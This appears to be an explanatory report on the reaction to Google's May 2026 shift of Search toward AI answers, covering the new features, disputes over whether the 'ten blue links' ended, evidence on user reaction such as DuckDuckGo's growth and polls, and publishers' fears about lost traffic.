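# The backlash to Google's May 2026 shift from search engine to answer engine

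## What did Google change in Search in May 2026?

Google announced a redesign of its search service on 19 May 2026 at I/O, its annual developer conference. The new search box expands for long questions and accepts text, images, files and videos. The AI-written summaries at the top of many results pages now lead straight into a conversation with an AI. Google also promised programs that would monitor the web for users and report back. *A new era for AI Search*, which Google posted that day, gives the fullest account of the plan.

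Google's new search features angered publishers, writers and many ordinary users, although such features normally interest developers and marketers. Critics said that Google was ending the "ten blue links", the ranked list of about ten websites that had been its results page since the late 1990s. They said the change would ruin publishers, deplete the web that Google's own answers draw on, and let Google decide for people what to believe. The update could provoke this reaction because so many websites depend on Google for their readers.

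### How a search becomes an answer

A search engine responds to a query, such as whether leftover cooked rice can go in the freezer, with a ranked list of links to pages made by others. An answer engine generates its own answer, usually with a few links to sources.

A search engine does most of its work long before anyone types a query. A program called a crawler downloads web pages, follows their links to find more, and saves copies. From those copies the company builds an index that lists the pages containing each word, like the index at the back of a book. When someone searches for "freeze cooked rice", the engine finds the pages that match those words and ranks them, using signals such as how closely the text fits the query and how many other sites link to the page. The person sees a title, an address and a line or two of text for each result. They decide which source to trust, perhaps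 a food-safety agency or a recipe blog, and have to click to learn much more.

An answer engine crawls and indexes the web as a search engine does, but it handles the question differently. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Google's version splits a request into many related searches, which Google calls "query fan-out", and writes one response with supporting links. The rice question might become one search about storage times and another about bacteria in rice that has cooled too slowly. The system gathers relevant material from the pages it finds and feeds it, with the question, into a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. The model then writes a few paragraphs that answer yes and advise cooling the rice quickly and eating it within a given number of weeks. The person can follow links to some of the pages, but only after the system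 has chosen among the sources and given an answer. The model also draws on its training, so a sentence in the answer may not match any page linked next to it.

Google runs two AI search products. AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the links on many results pages, whether or not the user asked for one. AI Mode is a separate tab where an AI answer replaces the ranked list of links and the user can ask follow-up questions.

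### The bargain with websites

Crawling means copying other people's work on an enormous scale, and for about 25 years most website owners were glad to allow it. Without any signed agreement, sites let Google copy and index their pages, and Google sent them readers. Visits that come from links on another service are called referral traffic. Sites made money from these visits through advertising, subscriptions or sales, while Google sold advertising next to its search results. Owners who disliked the arrangement could add a short file to their site with instructions for crawlers to stay away, but few did because hardly anyone would find a site that was missing from Google.

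The bargain held because the list of results was not much use by itself. A line or two about frozen rice rarely answers the question, so the searcher went on to the page. Google still copies the page, but when it composes an answer from it, the reader often has no need to visit, and the site may supply the material for nothing. This is the publishers' basic complaint, though Google disputes how many visits they have lost. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), told investors in July that the AI features in Search were sending "billions of clicks" to websites every week. He did not say how many clicks the same searches would have sent under the old layout, which is the figure publishers would want.

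### The steps before May

Google had been moving toward this change for two years. It launched AI Overviews in May 2024 and, in March 2025, released AI Mode as an experiment for paying subscribers. PPC Land (2026), a marketing industry news site, reports that Google opened AI Mode to all adult users in the United States on 20 May 2025, took it to Britain in late July, and added more than 40 countries and territories in October, for a total above 200. AI Mode had 75 million daily users by the third quarter of 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*.

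Several features in the May announcement were already in use or being tested. In November 2025, AI Mode gained interfaces that the AI builds on request, which *Google Search with Gemini 3* (Reid, 2025) presented alongside a new model. In December 2025, Google began testing a button on phones that led from an AI Overview directly into AI Mode. In May, Google mostly made existing features more widely available, moving them from a separate tab or from behind a subscription towards the main results page and everyone who uses it.

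Boero (2026) reported in *Google lance aujourd'hui la plus grosse révolution de son histoire* that France did not get AI Overviews and AI Mode until 22 July 2026, two months after the launch that Google had described as global.

### What Google announced, and what arrived

**The intelligent search box.** Google called the new search box its biggest upgrade to the box in over 25 years. It grows as the user types and accepts text, images, files, videos and open tabs from Google's Chrome browser. Its AI-written suggestions are meant to help people phrase a whole question, whereas the older autocomplete finished a few words. The rollout began on 19 May in every country and language that had AI Mode. PPC Land links the larger box to a change in how people search, as they type two to three times as many words into AI Mode as into an ordinary search. Google wrote that users would "continue to get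 a range of results", and according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reimagines search with AI agents and generative interfaces* (2026), a search would still bring up a list of results along with a possible AI summary.

**Follow-up questions.** From the same day, on desktop and mobile worldwide, a user could type a follow-up question into an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode, which kept the earlier question as context. This may have mattered more than the box, because it connected the page people already used to the product that has no ranked list. At the end of August, *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* (Kerns, 2026) reported that some AI Overviews on desktop were opening at full length, with an "Ask anything" field that had previously appeared only after a click on "Show more". Google had not announced that change. In July Pichai described AI Overviews and AI Mode as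 "one seamless Search experience". In October he said that Google was merging both with traditional Search, as Kanchwala reported in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. The line between search engine and answer engine is therefore harder to draw on Google's site than it was in 2025, when the user had to pick a tab.

On 19 May 2026, Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash, from its line of fast, cheap language models, the default in AI Mode for all users. Speed matters in AI Mode because users wait while the model writes its answer. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, said the model produced text four times faster than other leading models. On 12 November, Stein (2026), in *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, announced its successor. Southern (2026), in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*, added that Google was also using the new model for the hardest questions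 in AI Overviews. Tests of answer quality from May or June 2026 therefore concern a model that AI Mode no longer uses by default.

**Information agents** are AI programs in Search that monitor the web in the background and send the user written updates. In Google's example, someone looking for a flat describes the home they want once, in as much detail as they like, and then gets an update whenever a matching listing appears. The agents check blogs, news sites and social posts, plus Google's own live data on finance, shopping and sport.

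Google had promised agents "this summer" for subscribers to two of its paid plans, Pro and Ultra. They arrived on 12 June, but only for Ultra, the more expensive plan, according to Search Engine Journal. 9to5Google (2026) gave Ultra's price as $99.99 or $199.99 a month and said users could start an agent by including "keep me updated on" or "alert me when" in a request to AI Mode. On 28 September, Google began making the feature free to everyone worldwide. *Google Rolls Out Monitoring Capabilities In AI Mode To All* (Schwartz, 2026) quoted Robby Stein, the Google vice president in charge of the product, as saying that Pro and Ultra subscribers had been using it by then. Alerts come through the Google app.

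Agents could reduce visits to websites more than AI Overviews do. An AI Overview appears on a results page with links, but someone with an agent may not need to search at all. The agent's updates do include links, so a shop with the right trainers in stock could still make the sale, but a news site whose report was only a source for the update is less likely to benefit.

**Booking.** Google also expanded a feature that looks up prices and availability and then passes the user to a booking service. Its example was booking a private karaoke room for six on a Friday night at a place that serves food late. For home repair, beauty and pet care, Google offered to call businesses for the user. It promised to make all this available to everyone in the United States that summer, and by late November its showcase page for Search described the expanded booking as available.

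**Interfaces and mini apps.** Google uses the term "generative UI" (user interface) for interfaces that the model codes on the spot, such as a diagram or calculator, when these serve better than paragraphs. A search for "ph scale" can produce an interactive scale, and a follow-up can plot citrus fruits on it. In May, Google promised to make this free to everyone in Search over the summer. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews* (2026), by late August the feature was live worldwide in AI Mode, in English, and had started to reach AI Overviews, with the rest of the rollout due within weeks. Google now competes more directly with sites that depend on calculators and converters.

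Mini apps are tools, such as a fitness tracker or a wedding planner, that Search builds once and the user can return to. Google promised them "in the coming months", first to Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States. Of the features Google promised in May, mini apps are the hardest to confirm as released. In late November, Google's showcase page advertised interactive visuals and booking but did not list mini apps.

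**Personal Intelligence** lets AI Mode draw on a user's own data, such as email in Gmail and pictures in Google Photos, when it composes an answer. Subscribers had had it since January 2026. On 19 May Google extended it to nearly 200 countries and territories and 98 languages, with no subscription required. Users have to switch it on and choose which apps to connect. PPC Land had found in February that disconnecting an app did not delete the data already stored in the user's Gemini activity record, which the user must clear separately. In May Google said that Google Calendar would be added "soon", and the showcase page still listed it that way in late November. According to ケータイ Watch's *Google検索「AIモード」、Googleウォレットやドライブと連携できるように* (2026), on 23 November Google began connecting Wallet, its payments and tickets app, and said Drive and the Gemini app would follow within weeks.

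Personal Intelligence makes the new Search harder to study. If an answer depends on the contents of a user's inbox, two people who type the same words may get different answers, and an outsider cannot easily reproduce either one.

### Google's reasons

Google presented the redesign as a response to what people already wanted. It wrote in its post that curiosity "doesn't always fit into keywords" and that it aimed to combine "the best of a search engine with the best of AI". On this account, people had learned to type queries like "freeze cooked rice how long" because Search could not handle questions phrased as they would ask a friend, and now it can. At I/O, Pichai said Search had become "less about individual queries" and more like a continuing conversation.

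Google cited usage as its evidence. At I/O, Pichai said AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had over 1 billion after one year. Google added that AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch and that total searches had reached a record in the previous quarter. In October, Pichai said searches were growing faster, year on year, than at any time in five years, and credited the AI features.

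The 2.5 billion figure for AI Overviews is weak evidence of preference, because the overviews appear automatically when people search. The figure for AI Mode is better evidence, since for most of its first year people had to choose to open it. But Google kept adding ways to reach it during that time, and a monthly count treats someone who opened it once the same as someone who uses it every day. Queries may have grown because people find asking more rewarding, as Google says, or because a conversation takes five questions where a page of links took one, and Google has not separated the two in its announcements.

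Google hardly mentions competition in its own account. Fortune (2026) treated it as a main reason, reporting that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had caught Google "flat-footed" and that Google was now in a tight race with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. The two explanations are compatible, because if people like asking a chatbot whole questions, Google has reason to offer them one before they get used to going elsewhere.

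Short-term profit explains the change less well, because Google is, at least for now, steering people towards the part of Search that earns it less. Search advertising still grew by 17% in the second quarter of 2026 and 12% in the third. But in October, Southern (2026) reported in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* that growth had slowed for a second quarter running, and that one reason given was that AI Mode brings in less money.

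## Did the change end the "ten blue links"?

Sarah Perez (2026) declared the era of the "ten blue links" "officially over" at the start of her TechCrunch report, *Google Search as you know it is over*. The technology news site published it on the day of the announcement, and much of the later coverage borrowed her wording.

Perez expected AI agents to do more and more of the searching people now do themselves, and links to "become an afterthought". She also pointed to the new page's design, which encourages people to ask a follow-up question when they might otherwise have scrolled down to the links.

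Perez was more careful in the rest of the article than in its first line. She wrote that Google would drop users into AI-powered experiences "at times", which implies that they would otherwise get the usual page. She also reported Google's statement that AI Mode was not the default. "Officially" was her own word, since Google had not announced an end to the ten blue links. In a post that day, Google told users they would get a range of results "just like you do today".

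Barry Adams, a consultant who specialises in news sites, did not share her expectations about agents. Brooker (2026) quoted him in *What Google's expanded AI features mean for publishers*, an article for the British trade magazine Press Gazette. Adams doubted that many people would use the advanced features, because people search on impulse. Google has since made its agents free to everyone, but that doesn't address Adams's point about habit.

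### Where the phrase comes from

The "blue" in "ten blue links" comes from early web browsers, which showed links in blue, and the "ten" from Google's practice of listing ten results per page. People in the search business used the phrase as a mild insult long before AI summaries existed. In 2009 Yahoo, then a large rival of Google, promised the death of the "10 blue links".

Google had been adding other material to its list of links for years. In 2007 it began mixing news, pictures, videos and maps into the results, and in 2012 it added boxes of facts about people, places and things. Someone who searched for the time in Tokyo could read it at the top of the page without clicking anything. For many searches, the bare list of links was gone well before AI Overviews arrived in 2024. The redesign of May 2026 came too late to end that list, but it could end the links' position as the main part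 of the page.

### How the claim spread

Notebookcheck's *Google responds to concerns that Search is over* (2026) traced the alarm on social media to Perez's headline and her phrase "Instead of returning a simple list of links". Schneid (2026) quoted the headline the next day in Time magazine's *Google Shifts to AI Search, Heralding Major Change*. Schneid's own description left it unclear whether the list was staying, because it said that "instead of" the classic list, Google would "now also" generate a page with an AI summary.

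Other outlets described the change more dramatically. The introduction to On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, a radio broadcast of 27 May, said, "Instead of links, it gives you AI-synthesized answers." Computing's *Google Search is no longer about searching* said anyone hoping to find and assess information on the open web was "fresh out of luck". Campaign Asia made the claim in its title, *Google just killed search as we know it*. The Week's round-up of opinion, *Google: The end of web search*, quoted Perez's sentence about interactive experiences but cut it off just before her qualification, "at times".

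Some articles with "end" in their titles made the milder claim that the links had been demoted. Axios' *The end of the internet's golden age* (2026) described them as "demoted to a secondary offering", and Gonzales (2026), in *Google AI and the End of Search as We Know It*, wrote that they were "still there" but "no longer own the room". Techdirt's *Why Google’s New AI-Saturated Search Page Will Be A Disaster* (2026) carried the label "the-end-of-ten-blue-links", but its complaint was that Google had squeezed the links into a smaller space.

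Some people who liked the redesign used the phrase too. The Week also quoted Jason England of Tom's Guide, who welcomed the new search bar as a way through "an increasingly noisy internet" and said he would not miss the era of "10 blue links", though he worried about the websites that would lose visitors. He and Perez disagreed about whether the end of the list was a loss, but both assumed it was ending.

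### Was AI Mode now the default?

Perez's opening line would have been nearly true if Google had made AI Mode the default, because AI Mode has no ranked list. Moneywise's *'It just might be over. Like my whole industry'* (2026) reported that Google had done this and called it the most crucial part of the announcement. Sims wrote in *Google is remaking Search in ChatGPT's image* that the new box "will default to a more conversational mode".

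Google denied that the change ended the blue links. Within two days, a spokesperson told Phillip Lewis, deputy editor of The Huffington Post, that the move to AI Mode "doesn't happen automatically" and that people have to choose it. The company told Press Gazette that an ordinary text search or a picture search with Google's Lens tool still brings up the results page, with blue links as well as any AI response. To get to AI Mode, it said, a person has to follow up on an AI Overview, press the AI Mode button, or use the plus icon in the search box to add files and other material or use advanced tools.

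On this point Google was right and Moneywise was wrong. The default is what people get when they type a few words and press Enter, and Moneywise offered no evidence that this had changed. The confusion may have come from Google's post, which called Gemini 3.5 Flash the "new default model in AI Mode". Google meant that everyone who opened AI Mode would get the new model, but a hurried reader could easily think that everyone would get AI Mode. Schneid, for instance, reported that the new model would now power "the whole search bar".

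AI Mode did not become the default, which mattered to publishers. Lily Ray, the founder of a search consultancy, called this "a big deal" and said many businesses could breathe "a small sigh of relief". Ray still expected the new features to cut visits to websites "across the board".

Another search specialist, Jibon Kumar Jith, replied to Ray that the real trap was the follow-up question. The first search would still bring up the familiar page, but as soon as the person asked for clarification, Google would draw them into a conversation they could finish without clicking on anything. Adams was less worried. AI Overviews had already been passing people to AI Mode "to a certain extent", so he expected sites to lose only a little more traffic.

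Google's denial doesn't refute Jith's argument, because the default applies only to the first page. Suppose someone searches for "freeze cooked rice" and gets a summary with links below it. If they type "what about fried rice?" into the field under the summary, the next page shows an answer instead of a list of links. They chose to ask, as Google says, but they may not have realized that asking would take them off the results page. How much the default helps publishers depends on how often people ask these follow-up questions, and Google gave no figure for that in its May announcement.

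### Did the links go, move or lose their readers?

People who said the ten blue links had ended could have meant that Google had removed the links, that it had moved them to a less prominent place on the page, or that fewer people were clicking them. These claims need different evidence, but articles published in May and June often switched between them within a paragraph.

Google did not remove the links from ordinary search results. AI Mode has omitted the ranked list since 2025, before the May launch. In France, where neither AI product was available yet, the launch removed no links.

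Google even offers a results page that is closer to the old one than its normal results have been for years. The Web filter, which it introduced in May 2024, shows only text links, with no AI Overview. It appears on the results page next to the filters for images and news, sometimes inside a "More" menu. Computing's reader who wants to find and assess information on the open web can use this filter.

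The filter's serious weakness is that people have to know about it and choose it each time they search. Google offers no setting that switches AI Overviews off for good. The filter is the closest option, although Notebookcheck reassured its readers that "outright disabling" the AI result should still work. TechRadar noted that the new search box also came with no "No, I'd rather not" option, although Google had assured the site that using the box would not mean getting only AI responses.

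Some people have made the filter permanent. A Google results address that includes the code "udm=14" opens with the filter on, so people can set their browsers to add the code to every search. Readers commenting on the blog post *Google's Intelligent Search Box* (2026) recommended udm14.org, a website that serves as a shortcut. One commenter used Google's Web results as the default everywhere, but still clicked the "All" tab by mistake after looking at images and got "really confused". Another found the filter insufficient without "verbatim" search, which makes Google look for the exact words typed, and said using both was like searching the web in 2015. Only a few determined people go to this trouble. Most see Google's default results page, where plenty of other content competes with the links for attention.

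In *Google's New AI-Fueled Search Bar Threatens to Further Upend Journalism Industry*, written in early June, Owliaei (2026) and two colleagues at the news site Truthout described searches they had run themselves. In most of them, an AI Overview was followed by a heavy block of sponsored results, then a mixture of videos, short clips, trending posts and discussions. Links to sources such as news articles and research studies got "only a small fraction of real estate".

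Truthout's description is believable, but it does not establish how much changed in May. Truthout does not say how many searches it ran or compare the results with similar pages from before the redesign. It also has an obvious interest in the subject, and it appealed to readers for support in the same article. The AI summary was only one of several things pushing the links down, since sponsored results and videos had been taking space from them long before Google added AI summaries. The tests support the claim that ordinary links now sit low on a crowded page, but they do not show how much of the crowding is due to AI.

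Techdirt went further, writing that Google had confined the links to a small panel on the right of the screen. Its evidence was a screenshot from Google's announcement, which it printed directly after a passage about carrying on a conversation in AI Mode. AI Mode shows its sources in a side panel on desktop computers, so the screenshot most likely shows the page after a follow-up question. If so, it accurately shows AI Mode but is misleading about ordinary searches, where Google says the list of links still appears with the summary.

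People can click links less often even if Google leaves them in place. Moneywise cited a study by the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, in which people who saw an AI summary clicked an ordinary result about half as often as people who did not. Pew published the study in July 2025, ten months before the redesign, so it does not measure the effect of the May 2026 change, but it suggests that people were already clicking links less while they were still on the page. Of the things people meant by the end of the ten blue links, this loss of clicks matters most to publishers.

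### The page at the end of 2026

By the autumn, Google was taking less care to keep AI Mode and ordinary search apart. In May, Jay Peters of The Verge, quoted by Schneid, had imagined that Google might "someday" do everything in "one universal search box". Five months later, on the third-quarter earnings call that Kanchwala reported, Pichai said Google was working on something close to it. Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, took the call to mean that AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional Search were becoming one product. Search Engine Journal's headline was gloomier: *Google's Q3 Earnings Call Casts Shadow Over Classic Search* (2026).

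If Google fully merged AI Mode with Search, the dispute about defaults would be meaningless. Google's assurance that AI Mode is not the default means something only while AI Mode is separate and people can choose not to use it. Once a single page gives an answer, lists some links and takes further questions, the relevant questions are how much of the screen the links get and whether they are still a ranked list.

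Google may have delayed making AI Mode the default because it earned less advertising revenue from it than from ordinary search. In May, Ray predicted that Google would make the switch once it worked out how to earn as much from AI Mode. It had not managed this by October, and TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) noted that Google had not revealed how large the gap was. Google was trying to close it by bringing advertising in AI Mode to more countries.

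Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, also said that most AI Mode queries were "incremental", or extra to the searches people would have made anyway. If so, AI Mode has mostly grown alongside the results page rather than at its expense, which suggests the list of links could survive. The websites on the list could still lose visits, because someone who asks three follow-up questions instead of opening three links adds three queries to Google's total while those sites lose three visits.

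In mid-October, Budaraju (2026) announced in *More ways to connect with the web from Search* that Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews would get clearer links and more context about sources. That should help people who want to check an answer or read further. But the system picks these links to go with its own text, so making them easier to see does not bring back a list of results for readers to choose from.

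In November, some users lost the "Google Search" button. The Yeshiva World's *SEARCH SHAKEUP* (2026) reported that Google was testing a homepage that replaced the button with AI tools beneath the search bar. This is slight evidence about the links, since it was an experiment and involved the homepage rather than the results page, but it fits the direction Pichai described.

Later that month Elizabeth Reid, the Google vice president who runs Search, said on the podcast FOMO Sapiens that "people don't want purely AI, they want AI and the web" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI*). Her example of a page nobody needs any more was one that exists to give the time zone in Japan. But she said someone who used to spend an hour a week reading fashion blogs would not swap them for a chatbot, because they care about other people's opinions and want to belong to a community. Reid saw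 continuing demand for personal experience and in-depth research, and less for "very shallow surface level reporting".

She gave no figures, and Google has a strong interest in saying that people still want the web. But the distinction is sensible, and it helps explain why people described the same redesign so differently. The owner of a time-zone site could reasonably feel that the links were finished, and had probably felt that way for years, while a devoted reader of fashion blogs might notice only that there was more to scroll past.

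In the same interview, according to a summary by the search consultant Glenn Gabe, Reid called follow-up questions a strong way to show people that they can go further with the AI. So Google means to keep encouraging the step that takes people away from the list of links. The phrase "AI and the web" also doesn't commit Google to a particular layout. It could describe either a results page with ten ranked links under a summary or an AI Mode answer with three links.

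## Did users reject the new Search?

Many people complained about the new Search in May 2026, and some moved to a rival, but Google's accounts show no sign of a mass departure. Its revenue from Search and related products rose to $63.35 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and Google said searches were growing too. It is harder to tell whether the people who stayed wanted the change, because Google gave them few ways to refuse it.

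### The complaints

Within days of the launch, Techopedia's *Google Overhauls Search Experience With AI Agents* (2026) reported that many people on X disliked the idea of Google choosing what they saw of the web and giving them "automated answers they didn't ask for". Some called for a boycott, though Techopedia found no organised push for one. Most of the complaints it saw came from a fear that Google would replace the ordinary search box with AI Mode, which Google had not done.

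People had been annoyed with Google for years before the May 2026 change. Techopedia mentioned the sponsored results above the ordinary ones, and the pages that companies write mainly to rank well, which crowd out pages that answer the question. Users put up with both because Google still gave most of them the best results. Angry posts are therefore a poor forecast of whether they will leave.

The best-supported complaint was that users can't turn off Google's AI. Engadget's *DuckDuckGo reports a surge in installs after Google put more AI* (2026) quotes Gabriel Weinberg, the chief executive of the rival search engine DuckDuckGo, accusing Google of "force-feeding AI with no way to opt out". That is slightly too strong, because the Web filter hides the AI features for one search at a time. But a month after the launch, *Google Search is sending users to DuckDuckGo to avoid AI search results*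 (Bonggolto, 2026) reported that users still had no way to turn Google's AI search off.

### How big was DuckDuckGo's surge?

Weinberg had a business reason to complain, since his company, DuckDuckGo, is a small American search engine that competes on privacy. It quickly presented itself as the alternative to Google. On 20 May it replied to a thread on X about Google's new features, saying that its users could switch AI off and that it did not snoop on them. Engadget saw "quite a few posts" on Reddit from people moving to DuckDuckGo.

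DuckDuckGo soon began giving journalists figures. Engadget published those for the first six days, and the Thai news site Sanook (2026) repeated a later set that the company had given to the American site MacRumors.

| What DuckDuckGo counted | Period in 2026 | Compared with | Average growth | Highest day | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App installs, US | 20–25 May | The week before | 18.1% | 30.5% (25 May) | Engadget |
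| iPhone app installs, US | 20–25 May | The week before | 33% | 69.9% (25 May) | Engadget |
| Visits to its no-AI page | 20–25 May | The week before | 22.7% | 27.7% (24 May) | Engadget |
| Visits to its no-AI page | 19 May to late May | Normal level | About 84% | More than triple (28 May) | Sanook |

CyberInsider (2026) said the growth in installs was measured against the previous six days, but Engadget gave no count of installs or visits, so a reader can't tell whether 18% means a few thousand extra people or a few hundred thousand. Either number is probably small compared with Google's. If a search engine that handled 2 of every 100 searches grew by 30%, it would handle 2.6, which would be a very small loss for Google. Installing an app also doesn't mean a person has switched, since they can try DuckDuckGo on their phone and keep using Google at work.

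DuckDuckGo's growth is plausibly linked to Google's announcement. It began the day after and lasted through the Memorial Day holiday weekend, when DuckDuckGo normally sees less activity. The company also said that it grew several times more in the US than abroad, and concluded that people were reacting to a "US-centric announcement". Engadget questioned this conclusion because Google had released the new search box in every country that had AI Mode. Americans may simply have heard more about it.

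The most widely repeated figure was for visits to noai.duckduckgo.com, a version of the search page with no AI answers or chatbot and fewer AI-made images. On 26 June, Luis A. (2026) still reported in *DuckDuckGo triplica el tráfico de su buscador "sin IA"* that visits had tripled since Google's announcement. Visits did exceed three times their normal level on 28 May, but the average from 19 May was less than twice normal.

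DuckDuckGo was also promoting Chrome and Firefox extensions that make this page the default for address-bar searches. Anyone who installs one visits the page with every search, so a fairly small number of determined people could produce a large rise in visits. News stories about the first surge probably also sent some curious readers there.

DuckDuckGo also has AI answers and a chat mode, which people can turn off in the settings. Weinberg's pitch was that users should decide "how much or how little AI they want", so people who switched were not necessarily rejecting AI. In June the company posted a screenshot of Google's AI Overview recommending the no-AI page. Bonggolto reported that this seemed to happen when people searched for phrases such as "no AI", and people who search for those phrases have already decided what they want.

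These figures come from the first weeks, when irritation and curiosity were at their highest, and they can't show whether the newcomers were still using DuckDuckGo in the autumn. People who like AI answers could switch to chatbots such as ChatGPT, but they seem to have kept using Google as well. In September, *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026) reported that 95% of ChatGPT users still used Google, according to the web traffic firm Similarweb. The article also cited research that found fewer searches and fewer clicks. Both findings can be true, because the 95% figure includes everyone who still uses Google, however rarely they search.

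### What people told pollsters

A survey is a better guide to users' opinions than X or Reddit because it can reach people who never post about Google. The best-known survey predates the redesign. In August 2025, the Pew Research Center asked American adults about AI summaries in search results, and 65% said they had come across them at least sometimes. Of those, one in five found the summaries extremely or very useful, and 6% trusted the information in them a lot. Pew Research Center's *Google announces changes to Search* (2026), a newsletter published two days after Google's announcement, repeated these results. It gave the date of the survey, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the results for opinions of the new Search, which nobody in the survey had seen.

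About 13% of all adults had seen the summaries and found them very useful, and about 4% had seen them and trusted them a lot. That is little enthusiasm for something Google puts at the top of the page, but it isn't rejection, because the other four in five people who had seen the summaries include everyone who found them somewhat useful. A person can also find a summary useful without trusting it much, if they only want a rough idea or plan to check it.

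DuckDuckGo got a far more lopsided result from a public vote on AI in search that it held from 16 to 26 January 2026. Of the 175,354 people who took part, 90% were against it, according to Feedbagel's *DuckDuckGo sees 18% US install surge following Google's AI Search announcements*. The large turnout does little to make the vote reliable, because people chose whether to take part and DuckDuckGo already attracted those who wanted to get away from Google. Pew selects people to represent the adult population, so its much milder result deserves more weight.

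*Why Users Are Fleeing To AI-Free Search* (Taylor, 2026) reported that 57% of people preferred traditional search for important topics, and that roughly 82% had not used generative AI regularly. The article came out on 4 June, so these answers probably also predate the new search box. The 57% figure applies only to important topics. Someone may be happy with a summary about freezing rice and still want to pick their own sources after a medical diagnosis. A poll that asks only whether people like AI in search gives that person no good way to answer.

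### Google's evidence from usage

Google infers what people want from their behavior. Pichai (2026) told investors in April that people "love" AI Mode and AI Overviews and were "coming back to Search more" (*Q1 2026 earnings call*). On 19 May he said more generally, in an interview for a New York Times story, that "when people use our AI-powered features in search, they use search more." The Miami Herald also ran the story, as *Google changes its search box for the first time in 25 years*.

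This reasoning has some merit. Economists call it revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want better than their answers to a pollster do. Google's placement of its AI features also can't easily explain all of the evidence. In October Kanchwala reported that AI Mode queries were about three times as long as traditional searches, and people rarely type out a long question by accident. TechSpot reported that Google's Philipp Schindler called many AI Mode queries "upper funnel". Advertisers use the term for the early stage of shopping, when people are still working out what they want and a few keywords don't serve them well.

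Google made a more specific claim when only early testers had AI Mode. It said on its marketing site, Think with Google, that in big markets such as the United States and India, AI Overviews were driving over 10% growth in the types of queries that showed them. This figure is more useful than a total for all of Search because it ties the growth to the feature, but it doesn't show whether the extra searches came from people who liked the summaries.

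The totals that Google quotes most are weaker evidence. Pichai said in July that use of Search had reached an all-time high during the football World Cup, but a World Cup would send people to Google under any design. In October he claimed the fastest growth in five years but gave no number. Abu-Fadel (2026) noted in *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace* that Google also did not publish the total number of searches or divide the growth between its products, and that its results did not show whether AI answers were prompting extra follow-up searches.

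Growth in searches was also speeding up before the redesign. Search Engine Journal reported that searches grew faster in the third quarter of 2025 than in the second. The new box may have contributed to growth in 2026.

### Why more searches may not mean happier users

Searches can also rise because results have got worse. In 2012 Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft described an experiment on Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Those users each made over 10% more searches because they could not find what they wanted, and Bing's revenue per user rose by over 30% because they clicked on more advertisements. The researchers recommended judging a search engine by how often people come back to it, and warned against using the number of searches as a goal.

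By that standard, Pichai's remark in April that people were coming back more is better evidence than any record total. To test it, outsiders would need to know how many separate visits each person makes, and whether people who see AI answers return more often than similar people who don't.

Follow-up questions raise the same difficulty as the Bing bug. A person may ask a second question about rice because the first answer made them curious or because it missed the point, and both count as growth in queries.

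Revealed preference also depends on people having a real choice. Google handles roughly nine in ten searches worldwide, and for years it has paid Apple and other companies to make it the default search engine in their browsers. Someone who dislikes AI Overviews but keeps searching from the same address bar still counts as a user of the feature, unless they find the Web filter or leave Google and give up the parts of it they like. An off switch would let Google count the people who used it, but that number would understate the dislike because many people never change a setting.

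Steven Levy argued in Wired that even people who dislike AI will use AI search because it is convenient. This is the most plausible explanation of the evidence from 2026. The AI summary is already at the top of the page, and reading it takes less effort than opening three websites and getting past their pop-ups. If Levy is right, the complaints and the record usage can come from the same people. His argument would also explain why Pew found so little trust in a feature that most adults had seen, while Google's searches kept growing.

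Google could reply that choosing convenience is a preference like any other, and that seems right for a question about rice. But people can also want things that no single search expresses. Someone may read the summary every time and still want the recipe blog to exist next year, and Google's usage figures capture only their use of the summary.

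## Is it the "final knife in the back of digital media"?

AI answers take readers away from websites, and researchers measured the loss in a randomised experiment in early 2026. Publishers' traffic from Google was also still falling steeply that summer. How much the May redesign contributed to the decline is much harder to determine, because the experiment ended three months before it and the traffic figures also reflect everything else that happened that year.

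The phrase "final knife" comes from a headline listed on Ground News, a site that collects articles from many outlets. It is best credited to that headline rather than to a particular publisher or critic. The piece opens, "Who won the football game last night?" This is an odd opening for a complaint about 2026, since Google had been showing match scores above the links for years.

### Why publishers feared this change

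Many publishers had already lost readers who used to come from social media. TechCentral.ie reported that visits from Facebook had fallen by 43% over three years and visits from X by as much as 46%, leaving publishers to fall back on Google Search. According to Alta Journal, X began ranking posts lower if they linked to other sites, and Meta was testing a plan to charge businesses that shared more than two links a month on Facebook. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reported that chatbots supplied less than 1% of publishers' referrals, even after page views from ChatGPT had more than tripled in a year. The best reason for calling Google's change the "final knife" is that most publishers would have no obvious place to find new readers if Google stopped sending them too.

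After AI Overviews launched, people who wanted to know more than the summary told them still clicked through to publishers' sites. The follow-up questions that Google added in May threatened those visits too. "It just isn't necessary to click out as often, if at all," one publisher's head of search said in Digiday's *Publishers brace themselves for the zero-click era amid Google's AI search overhaul*.

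Digiday, a trade publication, spoke to eight consultants and publishing executives in the week of the announcement. An executive at a global news organisation said "the page view economy is now all but dead", meaning the business of selling advertisements on each page a reader opens. Michael King, who runs a search marketing agency, called it "a pretty dark moment for the health of the open web". But most of the publishers sounded resigned rather than shocked. One head of audience had stopped thinking of Google as a primary source of readers, and the magazine group Condé Nast already had teams forecasting what would happen if search sent no traffic.

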